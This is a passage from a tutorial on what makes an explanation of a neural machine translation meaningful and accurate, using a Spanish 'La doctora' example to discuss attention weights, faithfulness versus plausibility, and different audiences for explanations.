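# What counts as a meaningful and accurate explanation of a neural machine translation

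## How a translation model chooses its words

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to translate text from one language into another. The network turns the words of a sentence into numbers, performs millions or billions of arithmetical operations on them, and produces a sentence in the other language. That sentence does not show why it contains one word rather than another, which is what an explanation tries to supply. An explanation can fail because the person who receives it does not understand it, or because it does not match what the network computed. Judging the second failure requires an understanding of how the network computes a translation.

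The English sentence "The doctor finished her shift" can be translated into Spanish as "La doctora terminó su turno". "The" can become either the feminine article "La" or the masculine "El". Suppose that a model gives "La" a probability of 0.70 as the first word, "El" 0.25, and the rest of its vocabulary a total of 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) The choice between "La" and "El" depends on "her", which comes three words after "The" and is translated as "su", a word that can mean his, her or their.

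### One token after another

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Whole words alone would make a poor vocabulary because most of them are rare. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, counted about 875,000 distinct words in an English text of 140 million words, and 96.5% of them occurred fewer than 100 times, too seldom for a network to learn much about them. A model limited to the 30,000 most common words would have to replace about one word in 35 with a marker for "unknown". A model that uses pieces of words avoids this because it can represent a rare word as several common pieces. A real system might split "doctora" into "doctor" and "a", and the gender of the noun would then depend on a separate choice. The example treats every word as one token.

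Write x for the source sentence and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the translation y. The standard models define the probability of a whole translation as a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

The network computes each factor, which is the probability of one token given the source sentence and the target prefix (the part of the translation already written). The equation is the chain rule of probability and requires no assumptions about language.

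The model needs the prefix to make a noun agree with the article before it, choosing "doctora" after "La" and "doctor" after "El". It also needs the source sentence, because otherwise it would write fluent Spanish about anything. The reasons for a word can therefore change from one step to the next. At the first step the prefix is empty, so the choice between "La" and "El" must depend on the source sentence and on regularities the model learned in training. At the second step the prefix already contains a feminine article, so the model could choose "doctora" without using "her" again.

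With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 tokens or fewer than atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg points out, so no program can compare them all. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, here "La". Beam search keeps several partial translations and compares the products of their token probabilities. Suppose it keeps both "La" and "El", and the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "La" and 0.9 after "El" (again invented). Multiplying by the first-word probabilities of 0.7 and 0.25 gives 0.21 and 0.225, so beam search selects the masculine sentence even though "La" was much more probable as the first word. An explanation of the finished translation would then have to cover more than the first-word probabilities. The running example assumes greedy search.

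Researchers can also write the prefix themselves. In training, developers commonly feed the model the correct previous token from a human translation, even if the model would have produced a different one. This technique, called teacher forcing, is just as useful for analysis. If an analyst forces "El" as the first word, the model returns its probabilities for the second word of a sentence that it would not have written. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, fed models the same correct translation after two different prompts, which let them compare the next-token probabilities at each position. The choice of text matters because influence scores computed for a human translation may concern a sentence that the model would never produce. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, computed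 such scores for human reference translations in one part of their work and for the model's own output in another.

### Inside an encoder-decoder Transformer

Early neural systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and translated long sentences badly. Attention removed this limit by letting the model draw on different parts of the source at each step. The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on attention throughout. The original version has an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation.

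The encoder starts by replacing each source token with an embedding, a vector that the network learned in training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Several layers of self-attention follow, in which every position takes in material from every other. For each position the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query q of one position with the key k of every position, which gives a score for each pair, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

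attention weight on position i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The weights for one query add up to 1. The output at that position is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The last layer produces five encoder states, one for each source word, and each can reflect the whole sentence. For example, the state at "doctor" may contain information from "her" that the doctor is a woman.

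The decoder produces the translation. Its self-attention covers the target prefix, with later positions masked out. Cross-attention then connects the decoder to the encoder, taking queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder states. At the first step, the prefix holds only a start marker, so the information that decides between "La" and "El" must come through cross-attention. It can come directly from the encoder state at "her", or from the state at "doctor", where the encoder's self-attention has already mixed in information from "her". The model can therefore put a heavy attention weight on "doctor" even when its choice depends on "her".

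Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Marian-MT, an openly available family of small translation models, has six encoder layers and six decoder layers with eight heads per layer, so it produces 48 sets of cross-attention weights for every token it generates.

At the end the decoder converts its last vector into one raw score s for each entry in the vocabulary, and a final softmax makes probabilities of the scores:

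P(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σᵥ exp(s(v))

The ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. "La" is 2.8 times as probable as "El" (0.70 / 0.25), so its score is higher by ln 2.8, or about 1.03. Explaining why the model wrote "La" rather than "El" means accounting for that difference.

### Translating from a prompt

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, usually has only a decoder and no encoder. Its developers first train it to continue text, and it translates when a translation is the natural continuation of the prompt. Lasnier and colleagues used two types of prompt with open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. One names the two languages in an instruction and gives the source sentence. The other has no instruction. It gives a few sentences with their translations (usually five) and then the new sentence, and the model continues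 the pattern.

The product formula still holds, but every factor is now also conditioned on the prompt. The instruction, source sentence and target prefix form one sequence, and self-attention replaces cross-attention. An explanation therefore also has to cover the instruction and the examples, because they affect the output. For instance, they determine the target language, and output in the wrong language is one of the most common failures of these models. Information from "her" also reaches "La" by a different route. In the usual design, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so the vector at "doctor" cannot contain anything from "her", which comes later in the sentence. The model has to get that information from the position of "her" or from a later one.

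Language models took over competitive translation within a few years. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), which covers the yearly contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The organisers evaluated 60 systems the following year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 submissions used large language models, usually after further training, and that the best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, which won in 14 language pairs. Even the strongest systems still had trouble with gender choice and agreement in particular language pairs, the same problem as in the doctor example.

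*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry that covers all 23 translation directions. A language model writes a series of candidate translations under a prompt that asks for refinement. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes becomes the output. The final wording therefore depends partly on a vote, which the winning candidate's token probabilities do not reflect.

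*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports that commercial translation services score far below the leading language models. On texts from the 2026 contest, scored from 0 to 100 by language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol received 89.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Tencent's own largest translation model 85.6, compared with 66.5 for Microsoft Translator and 60.3 for iFlytek Translator. Tencent designed the scoring scheme and built one of the systems being scored, and automatic scores have misled before. Kocmi and colleagues found that the system with the best automatic scores in all but one language pair of the 2025 contest did considerably worse with human judges. But a second scoring method, with a different judge model, also put GPT-6.1-Sol ahead of Microsoft Translator, by about 15 points instead of 23. The ranking is therefore probably right, even if the sizes of the gaps are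 not. None of these figures measure how much people use each system.

Research on explanations has not completely moved to larger models. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did most of their analysis on Marian-MT, which has around 74 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They did less with mBART, which has 610 million, because its scores took more computation. Tencent's largest model has 30 billion, and a method that works on Marian-MT may not work on a model of that size.

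### Internal values, and who can read them

A translation model computes internal values as it turns the source sentence into a translation. These include the attention weights and the activations (the vectors and other intermediate numbers that each layer computes). An analyst can use these values to derive gradients, which measure how strongly a score or probability responds to a tiny change in an earlier number in the computation.

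All of this is available for an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download. For the five-word example, a model built like Marian-MT computes 1,200 cross-attention weights (5 source words × 5 target words × 48 heads), excluding start and end markers. If each embedding has 512 numbers, the gradients of the five output words with respect to the source embeddings contain 12,800 values. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who extracted such values with the software library Inseq, averaged the attention weights over layers and heads and reduced each gradient vector to its length, leaving a single score for each pair of source and target tokens. The analyst chooses these reductions, and a different choice can give a different picture of the same computation. Researchers can also intervene in an open model. Lasnier and colleagues replaced the activations of single attention heads with values from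 another prompt and measured how the probability of the correct next token changed.

A commercial service typically returns only the finished text. Some interfaces to language models also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which would be enough to reveal the 0.70 and the 0.25. But the parameters stay on the provider's machines, and customers cannot compute attention weights, activations or gradients without them. They can only change the input and compare the translations, for example by replacing "her" with "his" and checking whether "La doctora" becomes "El doctor". This can show that the word affects the translation, but not how.

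Open-weight models can also translate well. In Tencent's comparison, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest on the 2026 contest texts under the main scheme, although it was also one of the two judges.

### Word alignments in statistical translation

Statistical machine translation, which neural systems displaced in the second half of the 2010s, left a fuller record of how it chose its words. In the common phrase-based design, a program first went through a large collection of translated sentences and linked source words to the corresponding target words, a step called word alignment. From the aligned sentences, developers collected pairs of short phrases and counted how often each pair occurred. To translate, the system cut the source sentence into phrases, looked up candidate translations for each, and searched for the combination with the best total score. Each phrase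 in the output came from an identifiable phrase in the source, and developers could log the phrase pairs with their scores. The system used these links to produce the translation, so an explanation based on them was accurate, though limited.

A neural model has no such step, and Stahlberg warns against treating attention weights as a soft version of the old alignment. The old alignment would also have left some questions unanswered. For the doctor's sentence, it would link "La" to "The", "doctora" to "doctor" and "su" to "her". These links are correct, but they don't explain why the article is feminine. It is feminine because of "her", which is linked only to "su", a word that is the same for men and women.

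## Deciding what is to be explained, to whom, and by what standard

The link from "La" to "The" is enough for someone who only wants to know which English word "La" corresponds to, but not for someone with a different question. Before choosing a method, anyone explaining a translation therefore has to decide what the question is, who is asking it and what would count as a good answer.

### Four principles from NIST

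The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published definitions that cover much of this. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles for any AI system that has to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs, or for the process behind them.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
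- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The explanation principle is deliberately easy to satisfy, because the evidence need not be correct or intelligible. A printout of the 1,200 cross-attention weights behind "La doctora terminó su turno" would satisfy it, but would not be meaningful to most people. Explanation accuracy is a separate principle because people can understand an explanation that is false.

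Knowledge limits concern the system more than the explanation. In one of the report's examples, a bird classifier receives a picture of an apple and returns a message that it could not find a bird. A translation model has no such safeguard by default and can produce fluent text even when the input is in a language that was absent from its training data.

Explanation accuracy is also separate from what Phillips and colleagues call decision accuracy, which for a translation system means whether the translation is right. Suppose another model outputs "El doctor terminó su turno". An analyst finds that "her" in the source sentence hardly affected the article and that this model puts a masculine article before "doctor" in nearly every sentence. This explanation is accurate even though the translation is wrong, and a developer can use it to repair the model.

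Suppose the model in the running example produced "La" because of "shift", a word often used about female nurses in its training texts. The translation is correct, but attributing "La" to "her" would be a false explanation, and nobody would notice until someone entered "The doctor finished his shift" and got "La doctora" again.

### Accurate, plausible and meaningful

Most people would accept the explanation that mentions "her", whichever word the model really used. Researchers call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and usually call it faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in an opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that many papers confuse the two. They describe a separate component that learns from human-written explanations and then writes similar ones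 for a model's decisions, which can be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumorn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a related problem, explaining metrics, the programs that score translations. "Things became complicated" is translated into German as "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert", whose verb means "received", and a metric scores the translation 0.8 out of 1. One explanation for the score is that the verb is wrong but a reader can still infer the meaning. Another is that "Die Dinge" has eight letters. A translator will prefer the first, but the metric may be counting letters, and a reader can't rule that out from the wording of either explanation.

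The explanation about letters also shows that "meaningful" and "plausible" are different requirements, since anyone can understand it but hardly anyone would expect it to be true. Conversely, a linguist would find it plausible that the article agrees with the referent of a coreferential possessive, but this explanation means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the terms. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly notes that people may understand an explanation and still find it implausible at first, particularly when it challenges their existing beliefs. A developer who rates explanations by whether users like them will therefore mark down the surprising ones, and explanations that reveal a fault are likely to be surprising.

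Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot establish faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation matched its computation, they would not need the explanation. Human-made answer keys have the same weakness. If annotators marked "her" as the correct reason for "La", a method that always points to "her" would get a perfect score even on the model that relies on "shift". An explanation method also has to work on wrong translations, and an answer key based on what the model should have done does not show why it went wrong.

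People can still run tests, such as swapping "her" for "his", but they can't judge accuracy by how sensible the explanation sounds.

Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing an explanation's plausibility from its accuracy, though it comes from image classifiers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports on training methods meant to make models use the right parts of a picture. Some of these methods made explanations more plausible, but accuracy improved less consistently. One method increased the models' preference for the foreground object but could also lower the explanations' accuracy score.

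People don't reliably explain their own decisions either. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. A translator explaining why she wrote "La doctora" may get the Spanish grammar right and still not describe how she made the choice.

#### Accuracy in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a much larger computation and so loses information, which means it will always diverge from that computation on some inputs. A strict yes-or-no standard would therefore reject every method. They suggest asking for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might, for instance, be good enough for explaining the gender of articles in short sentences but poor for explaining idioms.

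They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness, and without a measure it is easy to excuse an explanation as "faithful enough". Later work has proposed some conditions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that principle, the explanation that mentions "her" implies that replacing "her" with "his" would produce "El". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires a check that could refute the explanation, since an explanation that fits every possible result provides no information about the model.

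Different measures of faithfulness can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that whoever picks a measure has to justify the choice, and names three kinds of grounds: what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves. Its case study is the notice in which a lender gives reasons for refusing credit, where the law helps determine what counts as a reason. Translation seldom comes with such rules, so the choice of measure depends more on what the explanation is about and what purpose it serves.

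### Four questions about one translation

"Why did the model write 'La'?" is the broadest question about a single word. A full answer would cover why there is an article, why it is definite, singular and feminine, and even why it is capitalized, with no natural place to stop.

"Why 'La' rather than 'El'?" is a contrastive question, and much narrower. Both words are capitalized singular definite articles, so the explanation only has to account for the difference in gender. The answer changes with the alternative. If the question is why the model chose "La" rather than "Una", the Spanish for "a", the reason should lie in "The". Phillips and colleagues note that people can find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not. This is a reason to name both words, since "Why not 'El'?" leaves the recipient to work out what the model did instead.

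The question "How does the model choose the gender of an article?" is about the system in general, so the answer has to hold for many sentences. For example, the answer might be that the model matches the gender of a pronoun if there is one and otherwise makes doctors masculine. Researchers call this a global explanation, and they call an explanation of one output or a small group of outputs a local explanation. An analyst can build a global explanation by summarising many local ones, for example from sentences that pair fifty occupations with "his" and "her". One sentence is not enough, because a model that uses "her" correctly in one sentence may fail to use it when ten words separate it from the noun.

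"Can I rely on this translation?" is a question about quality, and explaining the article cannot answer it, because the error may be in another word. The model's own probabilities may not be reliable evidence, because Stahlberg found disagreement in the literature about how well calibrated translation models are, that is, whether words with a probability of 0.70 are right about 70% of the time. Researchers in the separate field of quality estimation try to predict how good a translation is without a human reference translation.

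Explanations also differ in where they come from. Phillips and colleagues distinguish self-interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. A self-interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, is its own explanation because a person can follow it from the input to the result. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards, often by another program, and describes a model that nobody can read directly. The phrase pairs of the old statistical systems came fairly close to a built-in explanation, but a Transformer with 74 million parameters does not. Some researchers have nevertheless treated attention as a built-in explanation because its weights are part of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Leiter and colleagues add that access to a model's internals does not by itself make an explanation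 faithful.

### Three people who might ask

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues) argues that researchers should judge explanations partly by what people can do with them, and lists what different groups need. Developers want analyses of individual data points and ways of changing the model's behaviour. Domain experts want explanations in the terms of their field, and end users want a general reason in ordinary language that helps them decide whether to accept or overrule an output. For translation, it helps to distinguish developers, professional translators and readers who do not know the source language.

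The developer of the model that relies on "shift" needs to know that it does so, in how many sentences, and preferably where in the network. The explanation can be long and technical, but it has to be accurate. Leiter and colleagues warn that plausible explanations can harm developers by persuading them that a faulty system works.

A professional translator can see without help that "La doctora" fits "her". *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) notes that she also knows both languages and cultures, often has a specialist subject, and works from a client's brief that gives the purpose of the translation, where it will appear and who will read it. But she cannot see what the model based its choice on. If the English were "The doctor finished the shift" and the model wrote "El doctor", she would want to know that nothing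 in the sentence supported the masculine, so that she could look for the doctor's name elsewhere in the document or ask the client. She therefore needs a local explanation in linguistic terms, and only for the words where it would change what she does, because she has thousands of others to check.

The reader who knows Spanish but no English is in the weakest position. She cannot compare the translation with the original, and smooth Spanish may mislead her. Carpuat and colleagues report that fluency errors tend to lower people's trust more than meaning errors, although meaning errors can do more damage when people act on the text. "El doctor terminó su turno" is flawless Spanish, so it would not make her suspicious. She may also know little about translation. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) notes that users often fail to grasp its complexities, as well as those of the software.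 An explanation for her might have to begin with the fact that "the" has no gender, so any translation into Spanish has to add one.

Her main question is usually whether she can rely on the text. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) points out that lay users find numerical quality scores hard to interpret. It also cites research in which users felt uncomfortable when a system hid doubtful translations, and concludes that people would rather have a warning and some guidance. A note that the English text does not say whether the doctor is a man or a woman would probably help her more than a score of 0.62.

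People like her far outnumber translators. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators. Some of these users know the source language but not the target language. The stakes can be high for them all the same. In a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, 33% had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care.

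### Testing "'La' translates 'The'"

The statement "'La' translates 'The'" is true of the two sentences. Whether it explains anything depends on the question.

| Question | Meaningful? | Plausible? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "La"? | Yes, for anyone who knows that "The" is the English article | Yes | In part, if "The" led the model to write a definite article |
| Why "La" rather than "El"? | The words are clear, but they do not answer the question | No, a Spanish speaker expects a reason for the gender | No, the difference remains unexplained because "El" also translates "The" |
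| How does the model choose articles? | Yes | Yes, to people who imagine that the model replaces one word at a time | No, the model can draw on the whole source sentence and the target prefix |
| Can the reader rely on the translation? | The words are clear, but they do not answer the question | It may sound reassuring | It has no bearing on quality |

The claim that the statement answers the broad question "in part" still needs evidence. An analyst could change "The" to "A" and check whether the model writes "Una". If it does, "The" accounts for the definite article, and the statement is a decent answer to "why 'La' rather than 'Una'?"

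A high attention weight on the position of "The" would not make the statement an adequate answer about gender. The word "The" is the same in the sentence with "his", and the encoder may have mixed information from "her" into that position.

### How much detail to give

Nobody could read a complete record of the computation, though it would be perfectly accurate. The explanation "because of 'her'" is easy to read but leaves out nearly everything. Phillips and colleagues accept that accuracy and intelligibility conflict, and they allow different levels of detail. A neuroscientist explains a finding differently to a colleague than to an undergraduate. A tornado warning that tells people to take action omits the meteorology, which is right for people who have to act at once.

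The difficulty is to tell a simplification from a falsehood. Suppose that "her" contributes 0.90 of the 1.03 by which the raw score of "La" leads that of "El", and "shift" contributes 0.13. Leaving out "shift" is then a fair simplification, because without "her" the lead would almost disappear. If "her" contributes 0.40 and "shift" 0.63, the same short explanation is misleading: it names a real influence and hides the larger one. A recipient would wrongly expect the article to follow the pronoun. (The sums assume that the contributions of separate words are independent and can be added up, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind many methods and do not endorse.)

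According to *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, a coarse explanation is enough for teaching or minor decisions, but less simplification is acceptable as the possible harm grows. The explanation must remain true at every level of simplification, and experts in the field, together with the organisation that deploys the system, should decide which factors it must always mention. This seems right for the doctor's sentence. An explanation for a tourist can leave out "shift", but a hospital that translates staff records should know about it.

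More detail does not always improve understanding. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing more overloaded them.

### Whether a helpful explanation has to be accurate

Some researchers doubt that every explanation has to match the model's computation. Leiter and colleagues argue this for translation metrics. Suppose a language learner or a translator wants to know what is wrong with a translation. If the metric's score is correct and an expert finds the explanation of that score plausible, the explanation very probably describes the translation's real faults. This gives the user what she needs, even if the explanation doesn't match how the metric computed the score. Leiter and colleagues still consider faithfulness desirable here, but not necessary.

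The same argument applies to translation models. A Spanish teacher who says that "La" is feminine because "her" refers to the doctor teaches her student something true and useful, although she does not know what the model computed. If the model relied on "shift", the accurate explanation would teach the student nothing about Spanish. People also find each other's explanations useful, although the evidence on choice blindness suggests that these are often inaccurate accounts of how someone decided.

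Jacovi and Goldberg answer this kind of argument with an imaginary system that claims to mark the words in a text that mattered to a model. It marks random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users trust the model more when the marked words look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though every claim about what mattered to the model is false. The benefit comes entirely from a hidden signal about whether the output is correct, which a label reading "probably wrong" would provide without the false claims. They also describe a judge who uses a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the program reached it. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in such a case.

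An inaccurate explanation also fails when the recipient applies it to a new sentence. Someone who believes the model uses "her" to determine the doctor's gender will not check the translation of the next text, in which the doctor is a man.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of claim. "The article is feminine because 'her' refers to the doctor" is a claim about English and Spanish, which a bilingual person can check against the two sentences. "The model wrote 'La' because of 'her'" is a claim about a computation, which only evidence about the model can support. Leiter and colleagues are right that the first kind of claim can help without the second. But their argument requires a correct output and an expert to judge the explanation, and a reader who doesn't know the source language can't provide either. Accuracy is therefore necessary whenever an explanation is presented as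 the model's reasons, and it matters most for people who can't check the translation themselves.

### What to require of an explanation

Anyone who produces or judges an explanation of a translation can hold it to these requirements:

1. State the question. If it is contrastive, name the alternative word as well as the word the model wrote.
2. Name the recipient and the decision the explanation should help with, and check that such people understand it.
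3. Make clear whether each claim is about the two texts or about the model.
4. For every claim about the model, give a prediction that could fail, and test it without relying on how convincing the explanation sounds.
5. Leave out only what would not change the recipient's expectations or decision.
6. Say how far the explanation reaches (one word, one kind of sentence, or the whole system) and warn the recipient where the system itself is unreliable.

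## Reading attention weights as word correspondences

The oldest and easiest way to explain a neural translation is to look at the cross-attention weights. The decoder computes them anyway, so an analyst with an open model only has to save them. They form a grid with one row for each target word and one column for each source word, which researchers usually show as a heatmap. The analyst reads the largest weight in each row as a link from the target word to a source word, much like the word alignments in older statistical translation systems.

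Suppose that the first row of the grid for "La doctora terminó su turno" looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| | The | doctor | finished | her | shift | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The largest weight links "La" to "The", which is plausible but doesn't explain the gender. The weight of 0.05 on "her" makes the pronoun look unimportant. But if replacing "her" with "his" turns "La" into "El", the pronoun decided the gender despite its small weight. Either it acted through the encoder state at "doctor", or its small contribution was enough to put one article ahead of the other.

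### From 48 grids to one

A model like Marian-MT has 48 cross-attention heads, so it produces 48 grids for one sentence. The simplest way to combine them is to average them all. An analyst can also average the grids within one layer, or keep only those from a few heads that seem to track word correspondences.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) trained a German-to-English Transformer. When the model was about to write "student" after "a", its earlier layers put most of their weight on "ein", the German for "a", and its later layers put most of theirs on "Schüler", the German for "student". The largest weights in the earlier layers matched the word the decoder had just read rather than the one it was about to write. In the doctor's sentence, such a layer would link "doctora" to "The". An analyst who knows this can correct for it by assigning each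 link to the preceding target word.

### The alignment error rate

To find out which grid gives the best links, researchers compare them with links that human annotators have drawn. The usual measure is the alignment error rate (AER) of Och and Ney. Annotators mark the links they are certain of as sure and the doubtful ones as possible. S is the set of sure links, P contains the sure and the possible ones, and A is the set of links taken from the model. Then

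AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars stand for the number of links in a set. Zero is a perfect score.

The doctor's sentence has five sure links: The–La, doctor–doctora, finished–terminó, her–su and shift–turno. Suppose attention produces four of them but links "su" to "doctor" instead of "her". If the annotators marked no other links as possible, P equals S and the error rate is 1 − (4 + 4) / (5 + 5) = 0.20. If they had marked doctor–su as possible, because "su" refers to the doctor, the error rate would be 1 − (4 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.10.

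The statistical alignment program GIZA++ has an error rate of 21% for German-to-English translation. Ferrando's *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)* uses this figure as the reference point for neural methods. Links read from attention weights are usually worse. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, the average error rate over all layers was 68.4%. The best layer reached 47.7%, or 29.8% after the correction by one word. Picking a layer without checking it would therefore give mostly bad links, and measuring a layer's error rate requires human annotations.

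A low error rate is also weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because the annotators' links record which words people think correspond, and the model may have relied on different ones. The link between "The" and "La" counts as correct whatever the model used to choose the feminine gender.

The measure doesn't help with target words that have no counterpart in the source. "She called Maria" is "Llamó a María" in Spanish, which puts "a" before a person who is the object of a verb. English has no such word, so the annotators leave "a" unlinked. The largest-weight rule links it to a source word anyway, and the formula counts that link as an error whichever word it points to. If "Maria" caused the model to write "a", a link to "Maria" would be a good explanation, but it receives the same penalty as a link to "She". The model may also have written "a" mainly because of "Llamó", which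 is in the target prefix, so no link to the source sentence can express its influence.

The full grid of weights is even harder to judge than the links. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) points out that nobody can ask annotators to give each pair of words an exact weight, so there can be no reference weights to compare the grid against. Keeping only the largest weight hides how close the others were. For example, one grid in this tutorial connects "said" almost equally with the French word "dit" and with a full stop.

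### Different weights, same word

If the attention weights are the reason for a word, then very different weights should lead to a different word. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on a German-to-English model. It was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence one token after another, and it had only one set of attention weights for each output word, so there was nothing to average. At each step they replaced the weights, left everything else alone, and checked whether the model still chose the same word. They used three patterns:

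- Random permutation: shuffle the weights so that the largest falls on a different source word.
- Uniform: give every source word the same weight.
- Maximum removed: set the largest weight to zero and divide the total among the others.

The table gives the share of words that stayed the same. Function words are grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and content words carry most of the meaning.

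| Replacement | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Random permutation | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Maximum removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three | 68% | 21% |

Function words made up about two thirds of the output, so the last row amounts to roughly 53% of all tokens. In one sentence, the model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of the weight on "verfügbar". It still wrote "accessible" when Moradi and colleagues took that weight away and gave "alle" ("all") the largest share. A heatmap of the second set of weights would have suggested a different reason for the same word. The researchers regard their percentages as lower limits because they tried only a few of the possible replacements.

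The results for single words matter for the doctor's sentence because the disputed word is an article. "The" stayed the same in 82% of cases, but English articles have no gender, so a Spanish article may depend more on the source. The marker that ends a translation stayed the same in 94% of cases. Attention is therefore a poor guide to why a model stopped early and left part of a sentence untranslated.

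The model did use attention. When Moradi and colleagues set all the weights to zero, no content words stayed the same and only 9% of function words did, all of them commas. When they kept only the source position with the largest weight, 83% of content words stayed the same, so that position usually held enough information for the word. A word can also stay the same because the same information is available in several places. If the encoder states at "her" and "doctor" both show that the doctor is a woman, the model may still produce "La" when either one is removed, even if it normally draws on both. The experiment shows that the model could often produce the same word without the original weights, but those weights may still have contributed to it.

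#### Training attention to matter more

The same researchers later used the three patterns as stress tests. *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) defines the faithfulness of a model's attention as the share of output words that change under the tests. The researchers rejected alignment error rate as a measure of faithfulness, following Jacovi and Goldberg's objections to human-made answer keys. In an ordinary German-to-English LSTM, 76% of content words but only 32% of function words changed under all three tests.

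They then changed the training objective, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Leaving out the settings that balance its parts, the new objective for each word was

−log P(correct word) + log P(model's original word | altered weights)

The first term is the usual one. The second shrinks as the altered weights make the original word less probable, so training pushes the model to depend on its attention. Using both terms from the start worked badly, so Moradi and colleagues trained each model normally before adding the second term.

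| Language pair | Words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | Content | 76% | 89% |
| German to English | Function | 32% | 86% |
| Czech to English | Content | 78% | 89% |
| Czech to English | Function | 33% | 82% |

Translation quality did not fall. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, rose from 24.85 to 25.21 for German and from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech, averaged over three training runs.

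The models were expected to improve somewhat on the tests they were trained on, but training on one test also improved results on another. When random permutation was the only test used in training, the share of function words that changed under uniform weights rose from 48% to 97% in Czech-to-English translation.

It is less clear what a change in the output means for an explanation. If removing the attention weight from "The" turns "La" into "Una", the word passes the test, but the result shows nothing about gender because both articles are feminine. The procedure also produces a new model, and improvements in its attention do not help explain the old model's translations. Moradi and colleagues left the Transformer for later work because its many attention heads may differ in faithfulness.

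### What a weight carries

The weight is only half of what determines a source word's contribution. The output of an attention head at target position i is a sum over the source positions j:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the encoder state, and f(xⱼ) is the vector the head computes from it (the value vector, multiplied by one more matrix). A large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight alone.

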